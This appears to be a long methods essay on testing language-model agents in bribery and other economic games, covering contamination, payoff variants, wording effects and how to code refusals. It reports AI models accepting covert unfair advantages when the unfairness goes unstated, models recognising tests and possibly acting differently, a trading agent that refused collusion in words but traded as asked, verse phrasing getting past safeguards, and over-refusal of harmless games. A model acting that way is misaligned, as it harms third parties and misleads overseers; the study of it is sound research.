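The rules and results of the Bonn game have been public since 1999, and later papers on corruption have often summarised them. A model's training data therefore probably includes some account of the experiment's design or results. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes an agent's choices harder to interpret. An offer of 6 talers, for example, would look the same whether the briber agent had worked out that this transfer leaves both players with the same amount or was repeating the most common offer reported in a paper in its training data.

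A model that never offers a bribe may be repeating a published proof rather than avoiding corruption. The proof shows that, with selfish players, the briber pays nothing and the official chooses X in all 30 rounds. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models generally retrieve the textbook solution to well-known games from their training text, while people depart from it because they cannot carry out the full calculation. Teo predicts that models will behave differently in new games. However, some results in Teo's own survey of earlier studies do not fit this argument. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the textbook solution is to betray the other player.

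### The dispute over the naming game

The strongest argument about contamination concerns a different game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published the experiment in *Science Advances* in 2025. Software paired language-model agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. No agent could see the whole group's choices, yet groups settled on a single name. The researchers concluded that social conventions can arise among language models without central direction.

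Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have recognised the game and repeated the behaviour described in the literature. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the software cut each agent's list to the last name that had matched, so the design itself made further matches likely.

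In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that a model's ability to recognise a game does not show that it relies on its knowledge of that game. When they repeated the questioning and also asked about the number of players, every model assumed that it faced a single partner, whereas most of the literature on naming games concerns large groups. The models advised sticking to the first successful name, which would have obstructed agreement across the group because different pairs begin with different names. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that a small minority of agents committed to another name could overturn an established convention, whereas a model reciting the standard advice should have kept to the winning name.

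These are good reasons to doubt that the naming-game results were pure recitation, but they do little to rule out recitation in a bribery study. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because the literature does not specify which name should win, whereas the literature on the Bonn game reports the most common transfer and the share of rounds with a favour. They also worried about recitation in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. In informal tests in early 2024, most of the models they asked said that they had based their choices on published studies. A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence, though, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that reliance on prior knowledge is hard to test conclusively.

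Barrie and Törnberg consider two remedies. Disguising the game, for instance by using odd characters as names, probably won't work because its structure stays recognisable. Inventing an entirely new game would work, but the designer would have no human results to compare with. A third option is to keep the structure of the known game and change its payoffs so that the published behaviour is no longer profitable. In this divergent-payoff variant, a player who responds to the payoffs will choose differently from one who repeats the literature.

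### Twelve models and four versions of each game

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) presents SILICA, the largest test of this kind. It covers 9,115 runs and twelve open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with punishment, a set of bargaining games, a naming game, and the 11–20 game. In the last, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player.

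Bin Tareaf wrote four versions of each environment:

- C0 is the standard game.
- C1 has a new cover story and new names for the actions, but the same payoffs.
- C2 has a new surface and somewhat different numbers.
- C3 is the divergent-payoff variant. Cooperation always pays best in the prisoner's dilemma, the naming game rewards players for choosing different names, and the bonus in the 11–20 game goes to a player who asks for more than the other. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing.

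The ultimatum game shows why such a variant needs careful design. Two players divide 100 points. People tend to reject offers below about a third of the total, even though rejecting leaves them with nothing. If the variant gives the responder 40 points for rejecting, a responder maximizing its points should reject any lower offer. A model repeating the human pattern and a model following the payoffs would both reject an offer of 20 and accept one of 45. They would respond differently only to offers between about 30 and 40, and in the original design seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Each model played both roles, so those seven never received an offer that could show whether they were repeating the human pattern or following the payoffs.

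Bin Tareaf solved this by fixing the offers in advance instead of letting the models choose them. Every responder faced the same nine offers, which ranged from 10 to 50 points and were spaced most closely between 30 and 40. Each offer came up in twenty games, both in the standard game and in the variant. Each model's rejection rates across the offers show the threshold at which it switches from rejecting to accepting.

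| Threshold once rejection paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Where the payoffs required it | 1 |
| Moved in the right direction, but not to that point | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared only in the variant, at the usual human level | 1 |
| No threshold | 3 |

Only R1-Distill succeeded, and it was the only model in the group with special training in reasoning. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted those of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B came closest to recitation. It had no threshold in the standard game but adopted one of 30 in the variant, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37 when rejecting them would have earned it 40. Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, including offers of 10 when rejecting them would have earned it 40. An average rejection rate would hide these differences, because a model that rejects nearly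 everything appears to be following the new payoffs, while one that accepts everything appears to be reciting.

Recitation also showed up in the prisoner's dilemma. People often betray their partners in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. In the variant where cooperating always gave a higher payoff, that reason no longer applied, but Qwen3-32B still betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds, and never in the first nine.

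Bin Tareaf also asked each model, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. The answers predicted none of the measures of behaviour, so this question was less useful. The result supports the narrow point made by Flint Ashery and colleagues that recognising a game does not show that a model relies on that knowledge when it plays. It also means that a model's failure to name the Bonn game does not rule out contamination.

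The models also did not fully reproduce human results. In the standard public goods game, eight of eleven models began with contributions close to the human average, but none finished close to it, and only one showed the usual human decline. No model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. Whether or not they remembered published results, most of these models failed to respond sensibly to the payoffs, which was the larger problem.

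All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the count of one in twelve is weak evidence about the larger models that companies now deploy. The apparent benefit of reasoning training is based on one model, which completed only part of the programme. The method is more widely useful than these results.

### When the order of the options matters

Changing a payoff also changes the text of the prompt, and some models react to changes in text that carry no information. Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma prompt, keeping the wording and payoffs the same. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points from a baseline of 85%, and Llama-3.1's fell by 40. Only 8 of 71 comparisons testing changes that carried no information showed a significant effect, but a designer cannot know in advance which changes will affect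 which models.

If a model's offers change after a payoff change, the designer therefore needs to know how much they change when only the layout is different. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) includes this control. It uses a published game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The experiment varies the size of one player's prize and runs the game with twelve combinations of action labels and listing orders. In the bribery game, half of the prompts should list the favour first, and the labels should change too, since the original uses X and Y. The rest of the prompt should stay fixed. In SILICA, an instruction to reason step by step lowered one model's cooperation by 99 points, so if a variant added this instruction along with new payoffs, the designer could not tell which of the two had affected the offers.

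The order of the names on a list also misled Bin Tareaf for a time. In the naming game, six models agreed on a name almost at once, which looked like memory. But every agent had received the ten names in the same order, and in the five models with complete records, the first name on the list won from the first interaction. When each agent received its own shuffled list, these models still converged on a shared name, but they took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the software could register agreement. Both a shared preference among the names and some real adjustment between agents had contributed to the agreement, and the fixed list had hidden the adjustment.

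### Changing the payoffs of the bribery game

Suppose that a designer lowers what the favour pays the briber in the Bonn game from 56 talers to 44 and leaves everything else alone, including the fee of 2. If the official accepts a transfer of *t* and grants the favour, the players now receive

briber: 44 − 2 − *t* = 42 − *t*

official: 30 + 3*t*

The two amounts are equal when 42 − *t* = 30 + 3*t*, which gives *t* = 3 and leaves each player with 39. In the original game, the equal split came at a transfer of 6, with 48 each. If a briber still offers 6 in the new version, he ends with 36 even if the official grants the favour, while the official ends with 48. He would also have had 36 without a bribe, so he loses money on any offer above 6.

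A model that offers 6 in the original and 3 in the variant has followed the payoffs, while one that offers 6 in both may be repeating the published figure. Bin Tareaf's classification method can be adapted to count these cases. Offers of 3, 4 or 5 leave both players better off than no deal, so a model that makes such offers at least 70% of the time is classed as following the payoffs, one that makes them at most 30% of the time is classed as not following them, and the rest are classed as mixed. Rounds with no offer need to be counted separately, because the theory predicts that a selfish briber will pay nothing in either version.

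This change alone hardly tests the official, whose own payoffs stay the same. It also cannot detect whether a model is reciting the theory, because the theoretical prediction is still that the briber pays nothing and the official chooses X. Two further variants cover these cases. The table gives the payoffs before the fee and transfer, and the range of transfers that leave both players with more than 36 if the official grants the favour.

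| Version | Favour pays briber | Favour pays official | Both gain if transfer is | Equal split | Selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 | 30 | 3 to 9 | 6 (48 each) | no transfer, X |
| Smaller gain for briber | 44 | 30 | 3 to 5 | 3 (39 each) | no transfer, X |
| Higher cost to official | 56 | 18 | 7 to 9 | 9 (45 each) | no transfer, X |
| Favour benefits official | 56 | 42 | 0 to 9 | 3 (51 each) | no transfer, Y |

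When the favour costs the official 18 talers instead of 6, an official agent that still grants it for a transfer of 6 only breaks even. To find the smallest transfer the agent will accept in exchange for the favour, the designer can copy SILICA's fixed schedule and present it with every transfer from 0 to 9 in single-round games, in both the original and the variant. If a briber agent chose the transfers instead, it might be too cautious to make the offers needed to find that threshold.

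In the last version, the official earns 6 more by choosing Y whether or not anyone pays her, so backward induction now leads to Y in every round, with no transfers. An agent that chooses X as the official may be reciting the old proof. If it chooses Y for 29 rounds and switches to X in the thirtieth, it shows the same leftover habit as Qwen3-32B in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same idea applies to the group game of Baltaji and Varshney. They used only returns below 1 on contributed points, so the published account, in which a selfish member earns the most by free riding, holds for all of them. It would fail at a return of 1.2, because each contributed point would earn its owner 1.2 points. A member who kept points back and paid the leader for leniency would then lose both the extra return and the payment.

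### What a changed payoff can show

A model may fail to adjust for several reasons besides memory. The number 6 is also what the favour costs the official in the original game, and that cost stays the same when only the briber's gain changes. A model that sets its offer to compensate her but ignores the tripling of the transfer would make an arithmetic mistake and offer 6 in both versions. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, guarded against such mistakes by requiring each model to calculate both players' earnings before analysing its play. Six of nine models passed this test for the ultimatum game. Ross and colleagues then used 56 payoff settings, which is better than using one variant because a model that miscalculates can hit the right number once by luck.

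An unchanged offer may also be reasonable. In the original game, the smallest transfer that leaves the official better off is 3. A briber agent trying to pay as little as possible would offer 3 both there and in the version with the smaller gain, where 3 is also the equal split. The prediction that offers will fall applies only to models that split equally in the original game, so the designer has to check each model's original offers first.

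Adjustment does not prove that a model is free of contamination either. A model could remember that people in the Bonn game favoured equal splits and calculate the equal split for the new numbers. Adjustment shows that the model isn't just repeating a fixed figure, but leaves open whether it favours equality itself or is imitating a preference it found in the literature. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone claiming that reciprocity moved the agent. For some other purposes it doesn't matter, because an agent that reliably makes corrupt deals wherever they are profitable is a risk however it learned to do so.

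The variants also change how the pair's gain compares with the harm to outsiders. In the original game, a deal at the equal split gains the pair 24 talers and costs outsiders 48. With the briber's payoff at 44, the pair gains only 6 and outsiders still lose 48. A model whose choices take account of harm to outsiders would then have a stronger reason to refrain, so its behaviour would change for a reason unrelated to memory. It is safest to run the contamination check on the version without outsider harm and use the full game for the main study.

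To test whether the model has learned the published result, the designer can add an arm that names the Bonn experiment in the prompt, following Bin Tareaf's priming condition. If offers then move toward 6, the model has learned the result but was not fully relying on it before. If offers don't move, the model may not have learned the result or may already have been using it, and the designer has to use the payoff variants to tell which.

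### Recognising a test

A model that has never encountered the Bonn experiment might still infer from talers, numbered players and a table of payoffs that somebody is studying its behaviour. Changing the payoffs doesn't help with this, since a model that refuses bribes because it expects an evaluation will refuse them whatever their size. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may also behave badly because it has noticed that a simulation has no real consequences.

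Recent models are good at telling tests from ordinary use. Li and colleagues collected 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked twelve models to sort them. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit on how well models notice tests unprompted, because the question alerts them that a record might be a test.

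A designer cannot tell whether agents are reciting a published result by searching their reasoning for remarks about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some degree. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The internal signal for a given prompt hardly predicted whether the reply would mention a test.

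It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. However, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when tested and could restore its ordinary behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

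How much it matters that an agent knows it is in an experiment depends on the comparison. The students in Bonn knew they were in one too, so this knowledge makes the agent no less comparable with them. It becomes a problem when someone uses the result to predict what an agent will do with a real supplier's money. For that purpose, the designer should add a version that resembles ordinary office work and measure how recognisable each version is as a test. The question that measures this belongs in a separate conversation, like the payoff questions. If agents take bribes equally often in versions that differ widely in how much they look like tests, recognition is a less likely explanation for the result. However, such versions also differ in wording, which can affect behaviour on its own.

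### New human data and unpublished payoffs

Another way to avoid recited results is to compare agents with human data published only after the model's training ended. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior*, published in November 2026, draws on an experiment run between September and December 2023, in which 396 students in Venice played a bribery game in groups of three citizens and one judge. Citizens could contribute to a common project and offer the judge up to 5 points a round. The judge could accept or reject each offer and pay to punish citizens. A model whose training ended before these data appeared cannot have memorised the students' choices.

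A model that has not seen the Venice data may still know a good deal about them. The design follows one that Buffat and Senn published in 2018, and the researchers registered their hypotheses about the experimental conditions in 2023. A model could predict the new averages fairly well from older games of the same type, so a close match with the Venice data would not show that the agents act for the same reasons as people. The data are better suited to detecting exact repetition. They lose their value once newer models train on them, and an agent with web access can look them up, so the designer should switch off search during the game.

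Writing new payoffs is easier than running new human experiments. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, generated 883,320 games by combining different rules, choice ranges and bonuses derived from the 11–20 game. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one of them. The random draw lets them estimate how well their agents predict human play across the whole collection, including any games a model may have seen. They did not try to prove that every game was new, because no one can guarantee that a model's training text contains nothing relevant.

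A bribery study can do the same on a smaller scale. A designer could choose ten values for each player's payoff from the favour, ten for the payoff from refusing it, five fees and three multipliers for the transfer, which would give 15,000 versions. After discarding those in which no deal could benefit both players, the designer might draw 50 for the agents and have people play some of them. Comparing agents with humans would require this new human data, since the Bonn averages no longer apply once the payoffs differ.

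Researchers should draw the payoffs after the model's training has ended and keep them out of public code and papers until the study is complete. They should also check whether the company that runs the model may train on the prompts it receives. To register the study in advance without disclosing the payoffs, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the payoff file before the first run. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the payoffs, but readers can later check it against the released file to confirm that the researchers did not pick the payoffs to suit their results. Once that file is public, a study of later models needs a fresh draw.

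## Choosing the words and handling refusals

A bribery game can describe the same players, payment and choices in neutral terms, as the Bonn instructions do, or in morally loaded terms such as "bribe" and "public official". Economists usually prefer neutral wording because they want to see how people respond to the payoffs, and a word like "bribe" may provoke a response of its own. Loaded wording needs further care with language models because it may make a model refuse to play.

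Wording has changed people's behaviour a good deal in other games. *Neutral versus Loaded Instructions in a Bribery Experiment* (Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt, 2002) cites a prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated significantly less when experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" instead of the "Community Game". It also cites an experiment in which players were more than twice as trustworthy when the instructions called the other player a "partner" rather than an "opponent". One might expect an openly described bribe to have at least as strong an effect, and four experiments have tested this with people.

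### Four tests with people

Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt ran the Bonn game, including the 0.3% risk of disqualification, with 18 new pairs who received loaded instructions. These described the firm, the official and the harm to the public, and called the transfer a "private payment". They compared the results with those of the 18 pairs from the original experiment who had faced the same risk with neutral instructions. Bribers offered an average of 2.56 talers with loaded wording and 2.93 with neutral wording. Officials granted the favour in 32.4% of rounds with loaded wording and 43.3% with neutral wording, and rejected 21.3% and 12.0% of offers, respectively. All three differences point toward less corruption under loaded wording, but none was statistically significant.

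Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt suggest that the rules alone make people think of bribery, so naming it adds little. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. Given how much the pairs varied, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in favours runs from a fall of about 33 percentage points to a rise of about 11. Krajčová and Ortmann (2008), in *Testing Leniency Programs Experimentally*, question the null result for another reason. In each of the middle 20 rounds, the average offer was higher with neutral wording, and they report that a test on those rounds confirms the difference. One reason to exclude the first and last rounds is that players may still be learning at the start and reacting to the approaching end. But a test chosen after seeing the graph is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

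Hennig-Schmidt and Geng (2014), in *Sensitivity to Corruption*, repeated the comparison at a university in northern China, again with 18 pairs per wording. Bribers made an offer in 35% of rounds with loaded wording and 47% with neutral wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer among officials, who accepted 59% of offers with loaded wording and 78% with neutral wording (*p* = 0.047), and granted the favour in 21% and 41% of rounds respectively (*p* = 0.064). The acceptance result is fragile because the figures are averages across officials, a few of whom received only one or two offers in the whole game.

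The Bonn and Chinese estimates are compatible, even though they differ in statistical significance. Favours fell by 11 points in one study and about 20 in the other. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined fall of about 16 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 30. This is modest evidence that loaded wording reduces favours, but it assumes that the wording has the same effect in both countries.

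The loaded texts in Bonn and China never used the word "bribe", but Barr and Serra used it in their one-round game with 195 Oxford students. With abstract wording, 10% of bribers offered nothing, compared with 40% when the text described a private citizen, a public official and a bribe. When the harm to outsiders was high, the share offering nothing rose from 13% to 55%. When the harm was low, the rise from 7% to 20% was not significant.

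Among the Oxford officials, 26% refused every possible bribe under loaded wording and 10% under abstract wording, but this difference was not significant either. Barr and Serra suggest that students are citizens in real life but not officials, so the official's role may have felt artificial and encouraged them to act a part. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the Chinese experiment, in which students playing officials reacted to the wording and those playing firms hardly did. A simpler possibility is that loaded wording affects both roles somewhat, and each small experiment detected the effect in only one.

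Krajčová and Ortmann used a more complicated game in Prague, in which either player could report the other to the authorities. The loaded text included the words "bribe" and "bureaucrat", and 24 bribers read each version. Wording made little difference overall. When the bribe was small, however, men paid it more often under loaded wording than under neutral wording (67% against 52%), and women paid it less often (43% against 56%). Krajčová and Ortmann conclude that men and women respond differently. This result is too weak to build on, because only six women read the neutral text and seven the loaded one, and their pattern reversed when the bribe was larger. Women never paid the larger bribe under neutral wording but paid it 19% of the time under loaded wording.

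The table gives the main figures, with neutral wording first in each pair.

| Experiment | Loaded terms | Bribers | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | firm, public official, private payment | average offer 2.93 → 2.56 | granted favour 43% → 32% |
| Northern China | firm, public official, private payment | average offer 2.51 → 1.94 | granted favour 41% → 21% |
| Oxford | private citizen, public official, bribe | offered nothing 10% → 40% | refused every bribe 10% → 26% |
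| Prague | entrepreneur, bureaucrat, bribe | paid small bribe 53% → 60%; large bribe 22% → 25% | reported the briber more often, but too few cases to test |

Comparisons of agents with people should therefore match the wording as well as the payoffs. Agents that read about a firm and an official should be compared with the 32% from Bonn, not the 43%. The loaded texts also changed several things at once. In the neutral version a random draw disqualifies the pair, whereas in the loaded version the payment is "discovered" and the players are "punished". If behaviour changes, nobody can tell whether the official's title, the public harm or the talk of punishment caused it.

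### How wording moves language models

Early models could be extremely sensitive to the story around a game. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an older experiment's results from its published charts. By their count, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 prisoner's dilemmas described as a business meeting and in 296 of 300 described as a conversation between friends.

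Later models are also sensitive to wording, but by very different amounts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a standard text, a moralised one or one that emphasised risk. The largest difference in cooperation between any two texts was 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation moved by 77.7 points when the researchers changed only how the prompt set out the character the agent was to play, so a model that is stable under one change of wording may not be stable under another.

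A moral story usually makes models more cooperative. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) compared neutral versions of two games with versions about honouring a contract, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution. All nine models chose the cooperative action more often in the moral versions. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34% to 56%, and Qwen-3-235B's from 0% to 8%. But the moral versions added more than moral vocabulary. The privacy story, for instance, has users who lose something, while the neutral game has no users. A model that cooperates more may be responding to these added victims rather than to the moral wording. In a bribery study, the neutral and moral versions should therefore state the same harm to outsiders, even if one calls them "other participants" and the other "the public".

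Models react even to a bare table of payoffs, which might seem the most neutral text possible. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, each with the structure of a simple game. Adding explicit payoffs to stories in which private and common interests conflict reduced the share of choices that were best for everyone by 10.6 percentage points on average across 14 models. The fall was 15 to 30 points in several models and about zero in others, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Given only the payoffs and no story, models on average chose the self-interested textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time. Cobben and colleagues think that visible payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. A neutrally worded bribery game with a full payoff table could therefore produce more bribery than the same deal presented as an ordinary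 business exchange.

The closest evidence on corrupt offers comes from *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, by Zeng and Rudzicz. When the offer openly described the secret advantage as unfair, only two of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always turned it down. Both took the same advantage when the text left out the unfairness:

| Model | Offer | Unfairness stated | Neutral wording |
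|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | secret messages | 0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | secret hints | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | secret messages | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | secret hints | 0% | 49% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer labelled unfair may still accept the same advantage without the label. Part of the change may be reasonable, because the neutral text gave the models less information about the harm. But a real offer of this kind is unlikely to be labelled unfair.

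Zeng and Rudzicz also offered useful tools that were open to every player on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them, a difference that the unfair tools alone would not have shown. Because Claude refused the fair tools too, its refusal of every unfair tool is weak evidence of how it views unfairness.

### Why a loaded word can end the game

A person who dislikes the word "bribe" will usually stay in the laboratory and offer nothing, but a language model can reply that it cannot help with bribery. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training can also make them refuse harmless requests that look similar, which researchers call over-refusal. A model may therefore refuse to play a bribery game because of the vocabulary, in which case researchers cannot tell from the refusal how it would treat the exchange itself.

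Researchers have good evidence that single words can have this effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several collections of safe prompts, one with 80,000 prompts, that models refuse because of unsafe-looking cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested the cause directly by training five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. Each version had a different keyword, and only the answers to requests containing that keyword, about 51 of them, included an explicit statement of refusal. The other answers explained the problem without one. After training, each version was less likely to answer harmless requests containing its keyword, while its answers to other requests hardly changed.

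Removing the word "bribe" may not be enough to prevent refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to innocent phrases that accompanied harmful requests in training. If a model's training included many requests about corrupt officials, a phrase such as "payment to a public official" might trigger a refusal by itself. Rewriting a request in a different form can also prevent a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* cites work by Bisconti and colleagues in which harmful requests written in verse got past the safeguards of 25 leading models at up to 18 times the rate for prose.

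No study appears to have published a refusal rate for current models in a bribery game. Baltaji and Varshney report offers, acceptances and fines, and *SocialGym* reports bribes and inspections. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) reports corruption rates for simulated governments whose agents run on models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of these figures can substitute for a refusal rate. *Safety Instincts* (2025) gives one relevant example, in which a user asks how parents bribe university officials, supposedly for a sociology paper. The original model answered, but it refused after additional safety training. However, this user wanted instructions for a real crime, and a model might well refuse that and still agree to play a game.

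Nobody can look up the rate, so a designer has to measure it in a small pilot before choosing the final wording. The pilot should include every model in the study, because the effects of wording differ so much between models.

### Sorting the replies

A reply without a bribe can mean several things, and the software that runs the game may not distinguish them. A study needs at least four categories:

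| Outcome | What the reply contains | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the task | no move, and a statement that the model will not take part | missing move, marked as a refusal |
| Declining the bribe within the game | a valid move, such as a transfer of 0 from the briber or a rejection from the official | played, without a bribe |
| Unreadable answer | no move that the software or a reader can identify, and no refusal | missing move, marked as unreadable |
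| Playing with a stated objection | a valid move together with criticism of the exchange | played, with the move and the objection recorded separately |

The simplest procedure is to check first whether the reply contains a valid move. If it does, the agent has played, whatever else it wrote. "I find this unethical, so I transfer 0" is a declined bribe with an objection, while "I find this unethical, but I accept" is an accepted bribe with an objection. Only replies without a valid move need sorting into refusals and unreadable answers. Acceptance and favour need separate records, because an official who accepts the transfer and then chooses X has not declined anything.

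*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) shows why an agent's replies and actions should be recorded separately. A trading agent received collusive requests from a counterpart labelled UBS, and the researchers recorded both its replies and its trades. In some runs, they added a pattern associated with loss or blame to the model's internal activity. Across those runs, the agent traded in the requested direction after only 2 of 60 requests, both times after refusing in words, so counting only its replies would have missed both trades. One of the two was a sale out of a losing position, which the agent might have made anyway, so counting every matching trade as collusion could also have been a mistake.

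Software often fills in a default when it cannot find a move in a reply. If the default is a transfer of 0, each refusal is recorded as an honest choice, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *GT-HARMBENCH* counts any reply the software cannot read as a failure to choose the best action for the group, which makes the model look worse. Either default can distort the results when refusals are common, and reporting missing moves separately avoids the problem.

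An unreadable answer may just be a formatting mistake, so the experimenter can ask once more for the move in the required form, as long as the rule is the same in every arm. But an experimenter who keeps asking after a refusal until the model plays is measuring how long it keeps refusing. A study that does ask again after a refusal should report the first replies as its main result.

Some replies will be hard to classify, and a large study will probably use another model to sort them. That model's input should not reveal which wording the agent received, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Cobben and colleagues ran such a check on a model they used to classify reasoning. Two experts labelled 60 records, and the model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.74 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.79, so the model did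 almost as well as a third expert might have.

Acceptance rates should also count only rounds in which a bribe was offered. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* divides the number of bribes each judge rejected by the number of positive offers that judge received, which leaves out rounds where the judge had nothing to reject. The same rule suits an official agent. Without it, an official who was never offered a bribe would appear to have resisted 30 bribes in 30 rounds.

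### How much refusals can hide

Suppose the briber refuses the task in 40 of 100 single-round games, and 30 of the other 60 contain a bribe. The bribery rate among games played is 30/60, or 50%.

That figure is the rate for all 100 games only if the refused games would have gone like the others, and there is little reason to assume they would. Perhaps the model refuses when it treats the bribery as most serious, and would have offered nothing in any of the 40 refused games. The overall rate would then be 30%. If it would instead have offered a bribe in all 40, the rate would be 70%. The data alone are consistent with any rate from 30% to 70%.

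In general, if *N* games begin, *b* of them contain a bribe and *m* have no usable move, the overall rate lies between

*b*/*N* and (*b* + *m*)/*N*.

The gap between these bounds is *m*/*N*, the share of missing games. Running more games doesn't narrow it, so with 4,000 refusals in 10,000 games the gap would still be 40 percentage points. Sampling error widens the range further. With only 100 independent games, a 95% margin around each bound extends the range to roughly 21% to 79%.

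These bounds describe what the model would have done if it had played every game. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model may only need to know how often it actually pays a bribe when given this text. That figure is 30%, and it needs no bounds because a model that refuses has paid nothing. But it applies only to this text. If the model refuses because of the word "bribe", its refusals offer no protection against a supplier who writes "consultancy fee" instead.

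The bounds matter most when comparing two wordings. Suppose the neutral arm has 45 bribes and no refusals in 100 games, while the loaded arm has 30 bribes and 40 refusals in 100 games. The loaded arm then has a higher bribery rate among games played (50% against 45%) but a lower rate among all games (30% against 45%). Since 45% lies between the loaded arm's bounds of 30% and 70%, the results don't show whether loaded wording made the model more or less willing to bribe. If the loaded arm instead had 20 bribes and 10 refusals, its bounds would be 20% and 30%. Loaded wording would then have lowered the rate by at least 15 points, before allowing for sampling error, whatever the model would have done in the refused games.

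Refusals affect more games when both players are agents. If each refuses in 20% of games, independently of the other, then 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of games lack at least one player. An agent may also refuse partway through a game, such as in round 12 of 30. The earlier rounds remain valid, but the later ones are missing. Filling them with zeros would create a false decline in bribery toward the end, much like the real one that Abbink and colleagues observed in Bonn.

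### The case for each wording, and a design that uses both

Neutral wording makes a study easier to compare with the original game and probably reduces refusals. It also leaves the model to infer from the rules that a payment might buy a harmful favour. This is useful for studying how the model responds to incentives. But a model that accepts a "transfer" and chooses Y may not have recognised the transaction as a bribe, so its choice is poor evidence that it would knowingly take one.

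Loaded wording is closer to the situations in which people will use agents. A purchasing agent will deal with suppliers, contracts and officials rather than options X and Y, and it should recognise a bribe when it is offered one. If a model accepts a payment that the prompt calls a bribe, failure to recognise the bribe can't explain the choice. But a labelled bribe doesn't test whether the model can recognise one without the label. People who pay bribes rarely call them that, so an agent that turns down every labelled bribe may still accept a "private payment". Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt's text is a good intermediate version because it describes the firm, the official and the harm without calling the payment a bribe.

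A crossed design combines the wordings with a second difference, so that each version of one appears with each version of the other. Barr and Serra crossed wording with the size of the harm. The share of bribers who offered nothing was:

| | Abstract wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Low harm | 7% | 20% |
| High harm | 13% | 55% |

Greater harm added about 7 points under abstract wording and 35 under loaded wording. Neither comparison alone would have shown how much the effects of harm and wording depend on each other, but each cell had only 15 to 20 bribers.

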